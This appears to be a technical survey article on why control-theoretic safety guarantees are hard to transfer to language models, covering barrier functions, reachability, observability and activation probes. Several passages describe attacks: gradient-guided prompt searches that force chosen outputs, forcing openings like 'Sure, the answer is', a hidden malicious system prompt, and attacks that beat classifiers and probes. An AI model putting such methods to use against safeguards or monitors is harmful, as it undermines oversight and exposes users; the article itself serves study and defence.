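# Why control-theoretic guarantees are hard to carry over to frontier AI models

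## What a control guarantee promises and what it assumes

Control theory is the part of engineering and applied mathematics that deals with making changing systems behave as intended. Classic examples are an autopilot that holds an aircraft level and a cruise control that holds a car's speed. The field includes methods for designing controllers and for proving that they work. For a small system with a good mathematical model, an engineer can often prove that the system will settle at a chosen point or never leave a set of safe conditions. Such a proof covers every starting condition in a stated range and all future time, whereas testing covers only the cases someone ran.

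Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that generate text one small piece at a time, and they now power chatbots and software agents. The most capable are called frontier models. Developers train them to behave safely and then test them, but how they will behave in situations outside the tests remains uncertain. Since 2023, several research groups have treated the language model itself as the system to control, and some have proved theorems about it. How useful such a theorem is for a deployed model depends on its assumptions, which are easiest to see in a system with a single variable.

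### A system with one variable

The state of a system is the information that, together with the future inputs, determines its future behaviour (or, where chance plays a part, the probabilities of that behaviour). Inputs are what someone can set from outside, and outputs are what someone can measure. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and input. Take a heated tank whose state is one number x, the deviation of its temperature from the desired value, and let the rule be

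x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)

where the input u is heating or cooling. With u = 0 the deviation grows by a fifth at every step: from 0.5 it goes to 0.6, 0.72, 0.864 and 1.037. If the tank is safe only while |x| ≤ 1, it becomes unsafe at the fourth step.

A controller is a rule that chooses the inputs, and a feedback controller chooses them from measurements of the system. Here u(t) = −0.7x(t) is enough. Substituting it into the system's equation gives x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), so the deviation halves at every step. Engineers call the system and its feedback controller together the closed loop.

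This closed loop has an explicit solution, x(t) = 0.5^t · x(0), but for most systems nobody can write one down. In the 1890s Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to prove stability without one, using a function V of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory. *On the Stability of Datatic Control Systems* (2024) gives the condition for systems that move in steps as V(x′) − V(x) ≤ 0 for every state x, where x′ is the next state, with equality only at the target. For the tank, V = x² works, because its next value is (0.5x)² = 0.25x², a quarter of the current one. Stability in Lyapunov's sense means that a state that starts close enough to the target stays close to it. If V is continuous, the strict fall means that such a state also converges to the target.

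Textbooks mostly present Lyapunov theory in continuous time. Language models generate text in steps, so the discrete-time results are the relevant ones here. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018) collected these results with their proofs in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* because the only comparable work they knew of was in German.

### Staying inside a set

Safety usually requires less than convergence. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a standard reference, distinguishes stability, which means driving a system to a point, from safety, which means keeping it within a safe set. A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it remains in it. The closed loop 0.5x maps |x| ≤ 1 into |x| ≤ 0.5, so the tank's safe set is forward invariant. It is not forward invariant when the heating and cooling are off. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) uses a separate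 term, control invariant, for a set in which some allowed input can always keep the state, even if nobody has built a controller that chooses that input.

A barrier function turns invariance into something one can check a step at a time. It is a function h that is non-negative exactly on the safe set; for the tank, h(x) = 1 − |x|. The condition in *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) is

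h(x′) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

At each step, h may lose at most the fraction γ of its value. If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative, so the state can never leave the safe set. The condition typically permits a range of inputs. At x = 0.9 with γ = 0.5, the next deviation may be at most 0.95, which any u between −2.03 and −0.13 achieves. A smaller γ makes the controller start correcting earlier. With γ = 0.1, the weakest permitted cooling is −0.17. A common design lets another controller propose an input and changes it only when it falls outside the permitted range.

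A continuous trajectory can leave the safe set only by crossing its boundary. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) uses a classical theorem by Nagumo, which says that a condition on the boundary alone determines whether some controller can keep the state inside. But a system that moves in steps can jump from the middle of the safe set to a point outside, so the condition has to hold at every point of the set.

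The last basic object is the reachable set, which contains every state the system can reach from a given start under allowed inputs. Suppose the tank starts at 0 without its controller and someone can add or remove up to 0.1 at each step. The reachable set is |x| ≤ 0.1 after one step, |x| ≤ 0.22 after two, and |x| ≤ 0.5(1.2^t − 1) after t steps. This bound first exceeds 1 at the seventh step, so a saboteur limited to this input needs seven steps to make the tank unsafe. With the feedback controller running and the same ±0.1 acting as a disturbance, the reachable set stays within |x| ≤ 0.2. To prove safety by reachability, one computes this set, or a larger one that encloses it, and checks that it contains no unsafe state.

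### Six premises

Functions such as V and h are called certificates because verifying their properties proves stability or safety. The proof for the tank is short, but it depends on six assumptions.

1. The property is the right one, and its statement in terms of the state is correct. The proof keeps |x| at or below 1. If the tank cracks at 0.8, or cracks from a pressure that x leaves out, the theorem remains true and the tank cracks anyway.

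2. The inputs can produce the needed effect. Holding a deviation x where it is takes an input of size 0.2|x|. A cooler limited to 0.1 can therefore hold nothing beyond 0.5. From 0.6 the best it can do is 0.62, then 0.644, and so on out of the safe set.

3. The controller has the state to within a known bound. With a sensor error of up to e, the closed loop becomes 0.5x plus an error of up to 0.7e. The deviation then shrinks only to about 1.4e, and the safe set stays invariant only while e is at most 0.71. In larger systems no sensor reads the whole state, and it becomes a question whether inputs and outputs determine the state at all (control theorists call this observability).

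4. The dynamics in the proof match the real ones to within a known bound. If the true growth factor is a instead of 1.2, the closed loop is (a − 0.7)x, which converges for any a between −0.3 and 1.7. At 1.8 the deviation grows by a tenth per step while the controller runs exactly as designed. A small mismatch weakens a guarantee without destroying it: for a barrier function built on a simplified model, *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves invariance only for a set larger than the intended one, with a margin proportional to the model's error.

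5. Someone has checked the certificate everywhere the proof uses it. For the tank, one line of algebra covers every x. Where algebra fails, one can check finitely many points and cover the gaps with a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. The map 0.5x has the constant 0.5. Eleven points spaced 0.2 apart leave no x in the safe set more than 0.1 from a checked point, and so no value more than 0.05 from a checked value. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) develops this approach, and its certified set turns out to be empty unless a tolerance in the check is small enough.

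6. The controller acts in time. If the correction arrives one step late, a tank that starts at 1 first overshoots to 1.2 and then settles. If it arrives two steps late, the temperature swings back and forth with growing amplitude.

Errors in the state and in the dynamics share one margin. At the edge of the safe set, the closed loop moves the tank from 1 to 0.5, which leaves a margin of 0.5. A sensor error of 0.5 uses 0.35 of that, so the growth factor can be wrong by at most 0.15. An engineer who knows the bounds on both errors can do this arithmetic beforehand and change the design if the errors could exceed the margin. Without one of those bounds, the engineer has only a conditional guarantee, a theorem that holds if its premises hold, and nobody has checked some of those premises.

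### A language model as a dynamical system

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Most large models do this with an architecture called the transformer. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) describes three clocks on which a transformer evolves: training, layers and tokens. Training changes the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns. The weights do not change while the model generates text, so a controller that acts on a finished model has to deal with layers and tokens.

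The layer clock runs within a single pass through the network. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then a stack of layers updates these vectors one layer after another. The vector that the network holds for one token at one layer is that token's activation, also called its hidden state. Writing X(ℓ) for the activations of all tokens after layer ℓ, the update is

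X(ℓ+1) = X(ℓ) + f_ℓ(X(ℓ)).

Each f_ℓ has two parts. Attention updates each token's vector with a weighted average of information from that token and the ones before it, and a small feedforward network then transforms each vector separately. The model computes one score per vocabulary entry from the last token's final vector, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

This looks much like the tank's equation, and *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) builds on the resemblance. But each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step, and there are few steps. Farid puts the number of layers between 6 and about 100, and concludes that long-run concepts such as attractors need finite-time replacements.

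Several theorems show that, in simplified transformers, the vectors of all tokens converge to a single vector as depth goes to infinity. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues illustrate the effect on GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, by feeding the output of its last layer back into its first. After four passes, every position decoded to the word "The". But the smaller GPT-2 does not approach this limit at the depth at which people use it. Farid measured one ordinary pass through its twelve layers, using an alignment score that reaches 1 when all the vectors point the same way. The score began at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87 throughout.

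Each step of the token clock is one full pass through the model. After each pass, a sampling rule draws one token from the computed probabilities and appends it to the text, and all the layers run again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the rule always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), so generation is deterministic. At higher temperatures, the draw adds noise at every step, so a guarantee about the text has to be probabilistic unless it holds for every possible draw.

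On this clock the state is the context, meaning all the text so far from the developer, the user and the model. It grows by a token at each step, so the system never returns to an earlier state. When researchers describe a model as stuck in a repetition loop, they are referring only to the most recent tokens. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) instead keep the state at a fixed length by dropping the oldest token once the context is full. They also point out that the network has no memory of its own, so the same context always gives the same probabilities. Feeding tokens back into the context makes it a system with a state.

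Inputs can enter on either clock. On the token clock, they are tokens that a user or developer writes into the context. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) note in *What's the Magic Word?* that each new token comes either from outside or from the model, whereas in the tank the input and the system's own motion add up at every step. On the layer clock, the usual input is steering, which changes activations during generation without changing the weights. The simplest version adds a fixed vector v to the activation a with strength λ, which Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) write as a + λv in *When control meets large language models*. To make text more cheerful, for instance, v might be the average activation on cheerful sentences minus the average on gloomy ones.

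| | Tank | Layer clock | Token clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | one number | activations of all tokens at one layer | the context |
| One step | 1.2x + u | one layer, with its own weights | a full pass and the draw of one token |
| Input | heating or cooling | steering | tokens from outside |
| Chance | none | none | the draw, unless decoding is greedy |
| Length of a run | unlimited | 6 to about 100 steps | until generation stops |

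A model runs through all its layers to produce each token, so every tick of the token clock contains a full run of the layer clock. Steering acts between layers, but a safety property of a reply is defined over its tokens, so a proof about steering has to connect the two clocks.

### Sizes

The most general tool for safety proofs on nonlinear systems is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It computes the states from which some control can force the system into a target set despite any bounded disturbance. The standard method works on a grid over the state space, so the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, Chen and Tomlin (2015) say that problems become intractable at about five variables. They handle larger systems by splitting them into independent low-dimensional parts, which only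 works for systems that have such parts. The worked example in a later tutorial, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), is a car with three state variables. Proofs are possible for much larger linear systems, because solving a matrix equation gives a Lyapunov function, but a transformer is far from linear.

Llama-7B, one of the models that Bhargava and colleagues studied, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore has a state of about four million numbers at every layer, and frontier models are larger. Eleven checkpoints covered the tank, but with eleven per variable, five variables need 11^5, or about 161,000, and a single activation of Llama-7B needs 11^4096, a number with more than 4,000 digits. Checking every text instead is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10^4477 different texts of 1,000 tokens. Since proofs about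 language models can't rely on checking so many cases, they have to exploit structure or settle for a narrower claim.

### From 2023 to the present

In early 2023 the operator of a popular chatbot restricted public access after users led it to say things that ordinary readers found spooky or outrageous. This led Soatto and colleagues to ask whether a user can bring a language model to any state by choosing prompts. Control theorists call this property controllability, and Soatto and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to define it formally for such models. They concluded that a well-trained chatbot is controllable within the space of meaningful sentences. An adversary could therefore steer it anywhere in that space, but a designer could also build in safeguards that keep it away from chosen regions. This guarantee is conditional because it rests on a postulate about the function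 that the trained network computes. They note that an exhaustive search could test the postulate in theory but never in practice.

Bhargava and colleagues followed later that year with experiments. On three models with up to 40 billion parameters (weights), they searched for short prompts that would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. When the chosen token was the true next token of a Wikipedia passage, a prompt of at most ten tokens was enough in over 97% of cases. Each successful search proves that an output is reachable, so these results are evidence that the reachable set is large. But a safety guarantee needs proof that the bad outputs are unreachable, and a failed search doesn't prove that. They also proved a bound on which outputs are reachable, but only for a single attention layer, which is one component of the model.

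Researchers have since moved from studying what prompts can reach to building controllers. In a survey of the field, Nosrati and colleagues find that steering methods often work well in practice but generally lack formal guarantees. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe two exceptions. The first is a filter that uses a barrier function to remove undesirable words during generation. The second places one extra token in front of every prompt and adjusts it to prevent toxic text. The theorem behind the second method shows that, under mild technical assumptions, a classifier that computes a toxicity score from the model's state defines a barrier function for almost every choice of the model's weights. The safe set in that theorem is the set of states with an acceptable score, so whether the text is harmless depends on how well the score tracks toxicity, which falls under the first premise.

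## Choosing the property, the state and the inputs

In the tank example, the safety limit, the sensor reading and the state were all temperatures. With a language model, people mostly care about a property of text, such as whether a reply is harmful, but barrier and Lyapunov functions are easiest to use on vectors of real numbers. Proving a guarantee therefore requires choosing a state that suits either the text property or these functions, and that choice determines what the theorem is about.

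### Three choices of state

| State | What one can measure | What one can change | What a theorem is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the context | all of it, exactly | tokens added from outside, and the choice among the model's own | text |
| Activations at one layer | all of them, with access to the running model | the activations, by steering | regions of activation space |
| An agent's situation: files, accounts, permissions and the context | what logs and tools report | which actions go through | events in the environment |

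Bhargava and colleagues use the token sequence as the state and its last r tokens as the output. For a property that is a rule about strings, such as "the reply contains none of these 500 words", a theorem in these variables would be exact but narrow, because a paraphrase can convey the same meaning without the listed words. Tokens are also discrete, so they can't be changed by small amounts and there is no gradient with respect to the state. Even inserting the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

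Activations do have distances and gradients, which is why much of the control work on language models uses them. It is less obvious that they form a state, because the model predicts the next token from the last token's final vector alone, and that vector could have lost much of the earlier text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely give different vectors. They take two prompts and treat the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. A single choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case. Randomly initialised weights therefore give the two prompts different vectors with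 probability one, and this remains true after any finite number of training steps. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same vector.

So in an unsteered model, a single vector determines the text, and the text determines the probabilities of everything that follows. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches the same result for the model's next-token probabilities. But the theorem assumes exact real numbers, and computers round them. An activation of Llama-7B stored at 16 bits per number holds 65,536 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of 30,000 carries about 14.9 bits. Beyond roughly 4,400 tokens, there are more texts than vectors of this size, so some texts must share a vector. Even when the current vector determines the probabilities for the next one, the theorem gives no convenient equation for it. Nikolaou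 and colleagues' algorithm for recovering the text needs the activations of every token at a layer, and they leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work.

The third choice suits agents, which are language models that call tools and act on files, websites or accounts. Nosrati and colleagues note that agents must track a state across steps while their surroundings change. Some safety properties of agents can be defined exactly, such as making no payment above a limit or deleting nothing outside one folder. A filter on proposed actions can enforce these properties without any theory of what happens inside the network. However, the engineer needs a model of the environment, including parts that logs don't record. And if the agent may send emails, deciding whether an email is harmful again requires judging its text.

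### From harmless text to a score

Each text has its own activation, so the harmless texts define a set of harmless activations. This set consists of isolated points, and the only known way to describe it is to list texts and judge each one. A barrier function, however, needs a value everywhere the controller might take the system, including between these points.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) shows that, with probability one, the usual kind of steering vector, the difference between two average activations, produces an activation that no prompt produces. Someone could construct a vector that matches another prompt's activation at one token, but the two runs would then almost surely diverge at the next. The theorem covers only exact equality, so a prompt may still come close to the steered activation, and a steered and a prompted model can still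 write the same words. For a barrier function, this means the controller operates at activations where no prompt supplies a text to judge, so the safety score there is an extrapolation.

In practice the score comes from a classifier. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains its classifier on the model's activations for replies that people or an automated text classifier have labelled safe or unsafe. The activation at every token gets the label of the whole reply, so a harmful reply of 200 tokens yields 200 "unsafe" examples, including those from its polite opening words. The safe set is the region where the trained classifier's score is at least zero. The certificate can therefore depend on two learned approximations of human judgement, the text classifier and the activation classifier.

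Even if a proof correctly shows that the score never drops below zero, the model can write a harmful passage without violating the theorem if the classifier gives that passage a score of 0.2. A low error rate on a test set is little reassurance, because the test set contains activations from ordinary runs. The controller produces activations that it has pushed just across the boundary, and an attacker searches for texts that the classifier gets wrong. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on the classifier capturing the intended property. Attacks adapted to their defence still succeeded 53% of the time on one model, though some of those successes may come from their approximate model of the dynamics rather than from the classifier.

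A better classifier narrows the gap, but the labels limit how far. Soatto and colleagues argue that nobody can define toxicity by a procedure, so a model has to learn it from examples, and annotators disagree about the examples. On a dataset of paired replies, the best public scoring model they could find picked the less harmful one 72.0% of the time, compared with 51.7% for always giving the same answer. On four sets of forum questions, they measured how evenly people's votes split between two answers. The average entropy was between 0.77 and 0.85 bits, where an even split gives 1 bit and a three-to-one split gives 0.81. Those votes were about which answer was better, not about harm, but they show how much people can disagree on such labels.

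Their analysis also implies a drawback to keeping toxic text out of training. A model that has seen little toxic text recognises it less reliably, so an adversary has more ways to lead the model into a toxic state and needs no more turns to do it than with a model that has seen more.

### What prompts can reach

Choosing the inputs raises the second premise: they have to be able to produce the wanted effect. Bhargava and colleagues turned this into something measurable. Fix a piece of text x₀ that the controller cannot change, and place a prompt u of at most k tokens in front of it. An output y is reachable if some such u makes the model produce y after x₀. (Writing y into the prompt and stopping there does not count.) Now take a dataset of pairs (x₀, y). The model is k-ε controllable on that dataset if

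Pr[y is not reachable from x₀ with at most k tokens] ≤ ε.

The definition is statistical and relative to the dataset, so it allows some outputs to be unreachable as long as they are rarely targets in the dataset.

They also proved a condition under which an output of one attention layer is out of reach. For each token, the layer computes an average of vectors from all the tokens, weighted by exponentials of attention scores. Split the average for token i into a part from the m fixed tokens and a part from the k control tokens. Let g be the sum of the exponentials over the fixed tokens and s the sum over the control tokens. Both parts then have the same denominator, g + s. Let p be the component of the layer's output, computed without any control tokens, that is perpendicular to the desired output. To reach the target, the control tokens have to cancel p, which takes

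g‖p‖ ≤ s · σM,

where M is the largest length of a control vector and σ the most that the layer's value matrix can stretch a vector. Each control token adds at most e^α to s, where α bounds the attention scores between fixed and control tokens. The target is therefore unreachable whenever

‖p‖ > kγ, with γ = e^α σM / g.

The bound grows in proportion to k, so every extra control token shrinks the set of outputs that the theorem can exclude. If the control vectors may be as long as the fixed ones, g is at most m·e^α and ‖p‖ is at most σM. The condition can then hold only for k < m, so the theorem excludes no outputs once the prompt has as many tokens as the fixed text.

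The experiments give a lower bound on the reachable set by searching for prompts that produce particular outputs. Bhargava and colleagues built prompts of up to three tokens greedily, one token at a time. For prompts of four to ten tokens, they used greedy coordinate gradient, an algorithm that uses the model's gradients to suggest token swaps. Others had already used it to make chatbots produce objectionable content. The fixed texts were Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens.

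| Target token | Share reached with at most 10 prompt tokens |
|---|---|
| The true next token | over 97% on all three models |
| One of the model's 75 likeliest next tokens | at least 85% on all three models |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole ranking | 46% on Falcon-7b |

Some of the tokens that the model had ranked least likely became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the targets in the last row that the search did reach, the length of prompt needed was almost unrelated to the original rank. A low probability is therefore not evidence that an output is unreachable. These results were measured on Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b in 2023, with a single output token, and are not estimates for a current frontier model. Later work tests outputs of more than one token and finds less control. *GenCtrl* (2026), which estimates from samples which outputs a dialogue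 can reach, finds that current models are seldom controllable on simple tasks. The two findings are compatible, because *GenCtrl* calls a model controllable on a set of outputs only if it can reach every output in the set from every starting state.

### Which meanings a conversation can reach

Soatto and colleagues' claim that chatbots are controllable is about meanings, which they define as classes of sentences that a trained classifier treats as equivalent. A sentence is meaningful if someone could assemble it from segments of text on the internet. This definition excludes gibberish but not falsehood. A model is well-trained if, for some threshold θ above zero, every sentence it generates with probability at least θ is meaningful. It is controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input makes the model produce that sentence with probability close to one.

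The definition of "well-trained" is weaker than it looks. Because θ can be any positive number, it can be set above the probability of every sentence, and the condition then holds vacuously. The definition also doesn't ensure that a model can produce every meaningful sentence, which the argument requires. At any temperature above zero, the softmax makes every sentence reachable, but only in the trivial sense that every token gets some probability. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) raises the related objection that these probabilities may be negligible in practice. The argument therefore depends entirely on controllability with near certainty.

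Soatto and colleagues prove two theorems about a simplified conversation in which the bot and the user take turns adding one token. The goal is to set the last ℓ tokens of the context to any chosen values.

- A necessary condition: with the latest ℓ − 2 tokens held fixed, some choice of the older ones can make the bot's next token anything in the vocabulary.
- A sufficient condition: at one particular position in the context, with all other tokens held fixed, trying every token in the vocabulary produces every possible next token exactly once.

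If the sufficient condition holds, the user can always choose a token that cancels the model's own tendencies and replaces them with the desired one. Control engineers use the same technique, called feedback linearisation, on robots.

Real models are unlikely to meet the sufficient condition. It fails if even two substitutions leave the next token unchanged, and changing one word in a long passage often doesn't affect how the current sentence continues. If the condition held for a position just before Bhargava and colleagues' fixed texts, one control token would have been enough to reach every target. Their search with up to ten control tokens reached 46% of the evenly drawn targets. That search was not exhaustive, but anyone could check a single position by trying all 65,536 tokens in Falcon's vocabulary. The necessary condition is also demanding when ℓ is large. To control the entire context,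 a user would need to be able to produce any next token by changing only the two oldest tokens.

Soatto and colleagues get from tokens to meanings by postulating that a well-trained model maps meanings to meanings in a way that is "effectively" one-to-one and covers all of them. By "effectively" they mean that prompt engineering can invert the map with high probability. This postulate comes close to assuming their conclusion, and they call it the most fragile element of their analysis.

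Later theorems that seem to support the postulate are about different maps. The injectivity result of Nikolaou and colleagues, for example, is about the map from prompts to activations. Two prompts with different activations can still lead to the same next token. Since there are only 30,000 tokens and vastly more prompts, most prompts must share their next token with another prompt.

The claim that the map covers everything has stronger support. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that a transformer can produce any output vectors if its input vectors can be chosen freely. In common transformers, each block rescales its input x to a bounded size, processes it, and adds the result to x. The block's output is thus x + F(x), where the length of F(x) never exceeds some bound B. The output equals y when x = y − F(x). Since y − F(x) is never longer than ‖y‖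 + B, the function that takes x to y − F(x) maps a large enough ball into itself, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some x in that ball satisfies the equation. Jiang and Haghtalab illustrated the result with GPT-2. With suitable input vectors, its last layer decoded to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, written years after the model was trained.

A user who types text can't choose input vectors freely, because each token has a fixed vector. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that their theorems do not directly cover attacks by prompt. The same boundedness also prevents full control over two steps. If the first output vector becomes the next input, the second output can differ from the first only by a bounded amount, so pairs of outputs that are too far apart are unreachable. This is not evidence of safety, because nothing shows that harmful texts are among the unreachable pairs.

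Another difficulty is that confining the analysis to meaningful sentences excludes unusual inputs, as Bhargava and colleagues object. Soatto and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict the reachable set of a model given gibberish. But automated searches and attackers can both try gibberish. The evidence as a whole supports only the claim that prompts can reach a great many outputs, and nobody has determined the limits of the reachable set.

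### Who holds the inputs

A designer wants wide reachability because it makes it more likely that some input will keep the state inside the safe set. But a guarantee against adversarial users has to hold for every input those users might choose. Suppose a saboteur can add up to d to the tank's temperature at each step. At the edge of the safe set, the temperature deviation could then go from 1 to 1.2 + d, so the cooler must be able to remove 0.2 + d. A stronger actuator helps if only the designer has it, but if the saboteur has an equally strong one, the cooler can fall 0.2 short however strong it is.

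With prompts, the developer and the user share the same input. The developer's instructions and the user's messages are tokens in a single context, and the user can often write more of them. The attention theorem offers a developer with 500 tokens of instructions no protection against a user who writes 500. Averages are also misleading here, because an attacker can choose the target. A success rate of 46% on targets drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 65,536 is poor control for a designer, but it means an attacker could force any of about 30,000 tokens.

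Not every reachable output does damage. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that someone who must already know a harmful text in full to make the model repeat it gains no new information. But an attacker may need to force only the first few words, such as "Sure, the answer is", because the model tends to continue in a way that is consistent with them and so produces the rest. The danger is more direct with a robot, because an attacker may already know the destructive movement and only need to trigger it.

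The designer needs an input that users lack. Soatto and colleagues add to their equations a second input that the bot chooses after seeing the user's. The aim is to maximise the number of turns that the best adversary needs to reach a toxic state, while changing harmless conversations as little as possible. They do not expect a computable solution for today's models without further assumptions, such as linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

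Steering can serve as such an input when the developer keeps the weights private, since users can then influence the model only through text. The results of Mishra and colleagues imply that a successful steering attack does not show that any prompt could do the same, so a guarantee for a closed model need not cover every activation that steering could produce. If the developer publishes the weights, the guarantee must cover all of those activations, and an attacker can also switch the controller off.

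## Estimating the state from what can be measured

Steering gives a developer an input that users lack, but a feedback controller also needs measurements to determine when to use it. The proof for the tank assumed that the controller has a value for the state that is accurate to within a known bound. A classical result in control theory shows how much can go wrong when a controller uses an estimate instead of the true state, even if the estimate is the best available.

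### Doyle's counterexample

A linear-quadratic regulator is a feedback controller for a linear system that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared inputs. If it measures the whole state and acts in continuous time, it has a guaranteed stability margin, so the closed loop stays stable even if the actuator delivers only a little over half of the commanded input, or any amount more than commanded. Sensors rarely measure the whole state, so engineers add a Kalman filter to estimate it. The filter runs a model of the system alongside the real one and corrects the model's state with each new measurement. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, no other estimator has a smaller mean squared error.

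Under the separation principle, engineers can design the regulator and the filter independently, and the combination is stable and optimal. But *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that the combination has no guaranteed stability margins.

The proof is an example with two state variables and a sensor that reads only one of them. Let f be the regulator's gain, d the filter's gain, and m the ratio of the delivered input to the commanded one, so that m = 1 is an actuator that works as designed. Stability requires

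1 + (1 − m)df > 0,

which means that m must stay below 1 + 1/(df). With f = d = 10, an actuator that delivers slightly over 1% too much makes the system unstable. If the same regulator measured the true state, it would tolerate any m above 0.2. Both gains can be arbitrarily large, so the margin can be arbitrarily small. The gains grow when the designer makes control effort cheaper or assumes more noise in the system, and Doyle remarks that engineers had often used those very settings in the hope of making a design more robust.

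The tank shows why the separation principle doesn't prevent this. Suppose the controller keeps an estimate x̂ of the deviation, corrects it at each step by a fraction L of the difference between the measurement and the estimate, and applies u = −0.7x̂. Leaving out noise, the estimation error ε = x − x̂ follows

ε(t+1) = (1.2 − L)ε(t) + (m − 1)u(t).

If m = 1, the last term is zero and the error shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on the controller's actions. This is the separation principle, and it holds only when the filter's model is exact. For any other m, the controller's actions cause estimation errors, which then change its actions.

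Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design. He also suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter, so that the filter relies less on its model. Similarly, for language models, an accurate sensor and an effective steering method that were tested separately can still work badly together in a closed loop.

### How much sensor error the tank tolerates

With the feedback rule u = −0.7x, the tank's safe set stays invariant only while the sensor error e is at most about 0.71. A better controller could raise this limit, but no controller can guarantee safety if e is above about 0.83, however powerful its heating and cooling. When the sensor reads 0, the true deviation may be anywhere between −e and e. Whatever input the controller applies, those two extremes are 2.4e apart one step later. The safe set is 2 wide, so both can be inside it only if 2.4e is at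 most 2.

A developer can read every activation in a language model without sensor error, but nobody knows exactly what the activations mean. An outside user sees only text and has to infer everything else.

### What the text reveals

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) were, to their knowledge, the first to study the observability of language models. Their paper, *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, was published in 2025 as *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models*. They call a model observable for a given prompt if only one trajectory of internal states could have produced the text the user sees.

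Liu and colleagues prove that an ordinary language model is observable if the user can see the whole context. The proof is short because, when time is counted in tokens, the state is the context itself. Each step adds one token that the user sees, so a user who knows the starting text knows every later state. A user who doesn't know it can wait until visible output has filled the context window. The theorem assumes that the network and the rule for choosing tokens are deterministic, and that only tokens go back into the model. They also show that if a model feeds back vectors instead of tokens, its output may never determine its state.

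Commercial chatbots usually break the first condition, because the developer starts the context with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user can't see. To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B a hidden system prompt of one token, chosen from 100 options, and a visible user prompt from a collection of film reviews. The models then generated up to 100 tokens greedily. The largest group of hidden prompts that produced identical text contained about 35% of the options for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B.

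These results are consistent with the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost surely produce different activations, because greedy decoding shows the user only the top-ranked token, and many different activations rank the same token first. A well-chosen prompt can reveal more. On GPT-2, Liu and colleagues optimised the user's prompt to distinguish between 1,000 possible hidden tokens, and cut the largest group that still could not be told apart to 1% of them. However, the optimised prompt was a freely chosen vector rather than text, so no user could type it.

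A hidden prompt can also be malicious. Liu and colleagues constructed one for LLaMA-2-7B, again a vector and not a word. Asked about the dangers of language models, the model gave the same first sentence as it would have without the prompt, then recommended a link. A user could not have told from the first sentence alone which of the two states the model was in. Constructing such prompts took less than ten minutes on old consumer graphics cards.

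This limits what a user or an outside auditor can verify from conversations alone. It doesn't weaken a guarantee that the developer checks, because the developer knows the system prompt.

### Probes as sensors

Developers, by contrast, have all the numbers inside the model but need to work out from them whether, for example, it is helping with a cyberattack. Researchers disagree about how easily these numbers can be interpreted. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated from preliminary audits of one model, Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of its neurons have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important result but doubts that interpretability will soon be solved. Even with a complete list of neurons and their functions, developers would still need to work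 out which combinations of activity correspond to harmful text.

Training a probe on labelled examples avoids that question. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trains probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers run labelled prompts through the model, store the activations from a middle layer, and fit a small classifier to them. The simplest version is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in each token's activation and averages the result over all tokens. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system intervenes. Because the model computes the activations anyway, running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having another language model read each prompt. This work informed the probes that now monitor user-facing versions of Gemini.

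Kramár and colleagues trained their probes mostly on short prompts, then tested them on several kinds of data, including attacks buried in hundreds of thousands of tokens of code and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story.

| | Linear probe, average over tokens | Attention probe, best window of 10 tokens | Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
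|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Long-context attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 6.1% |
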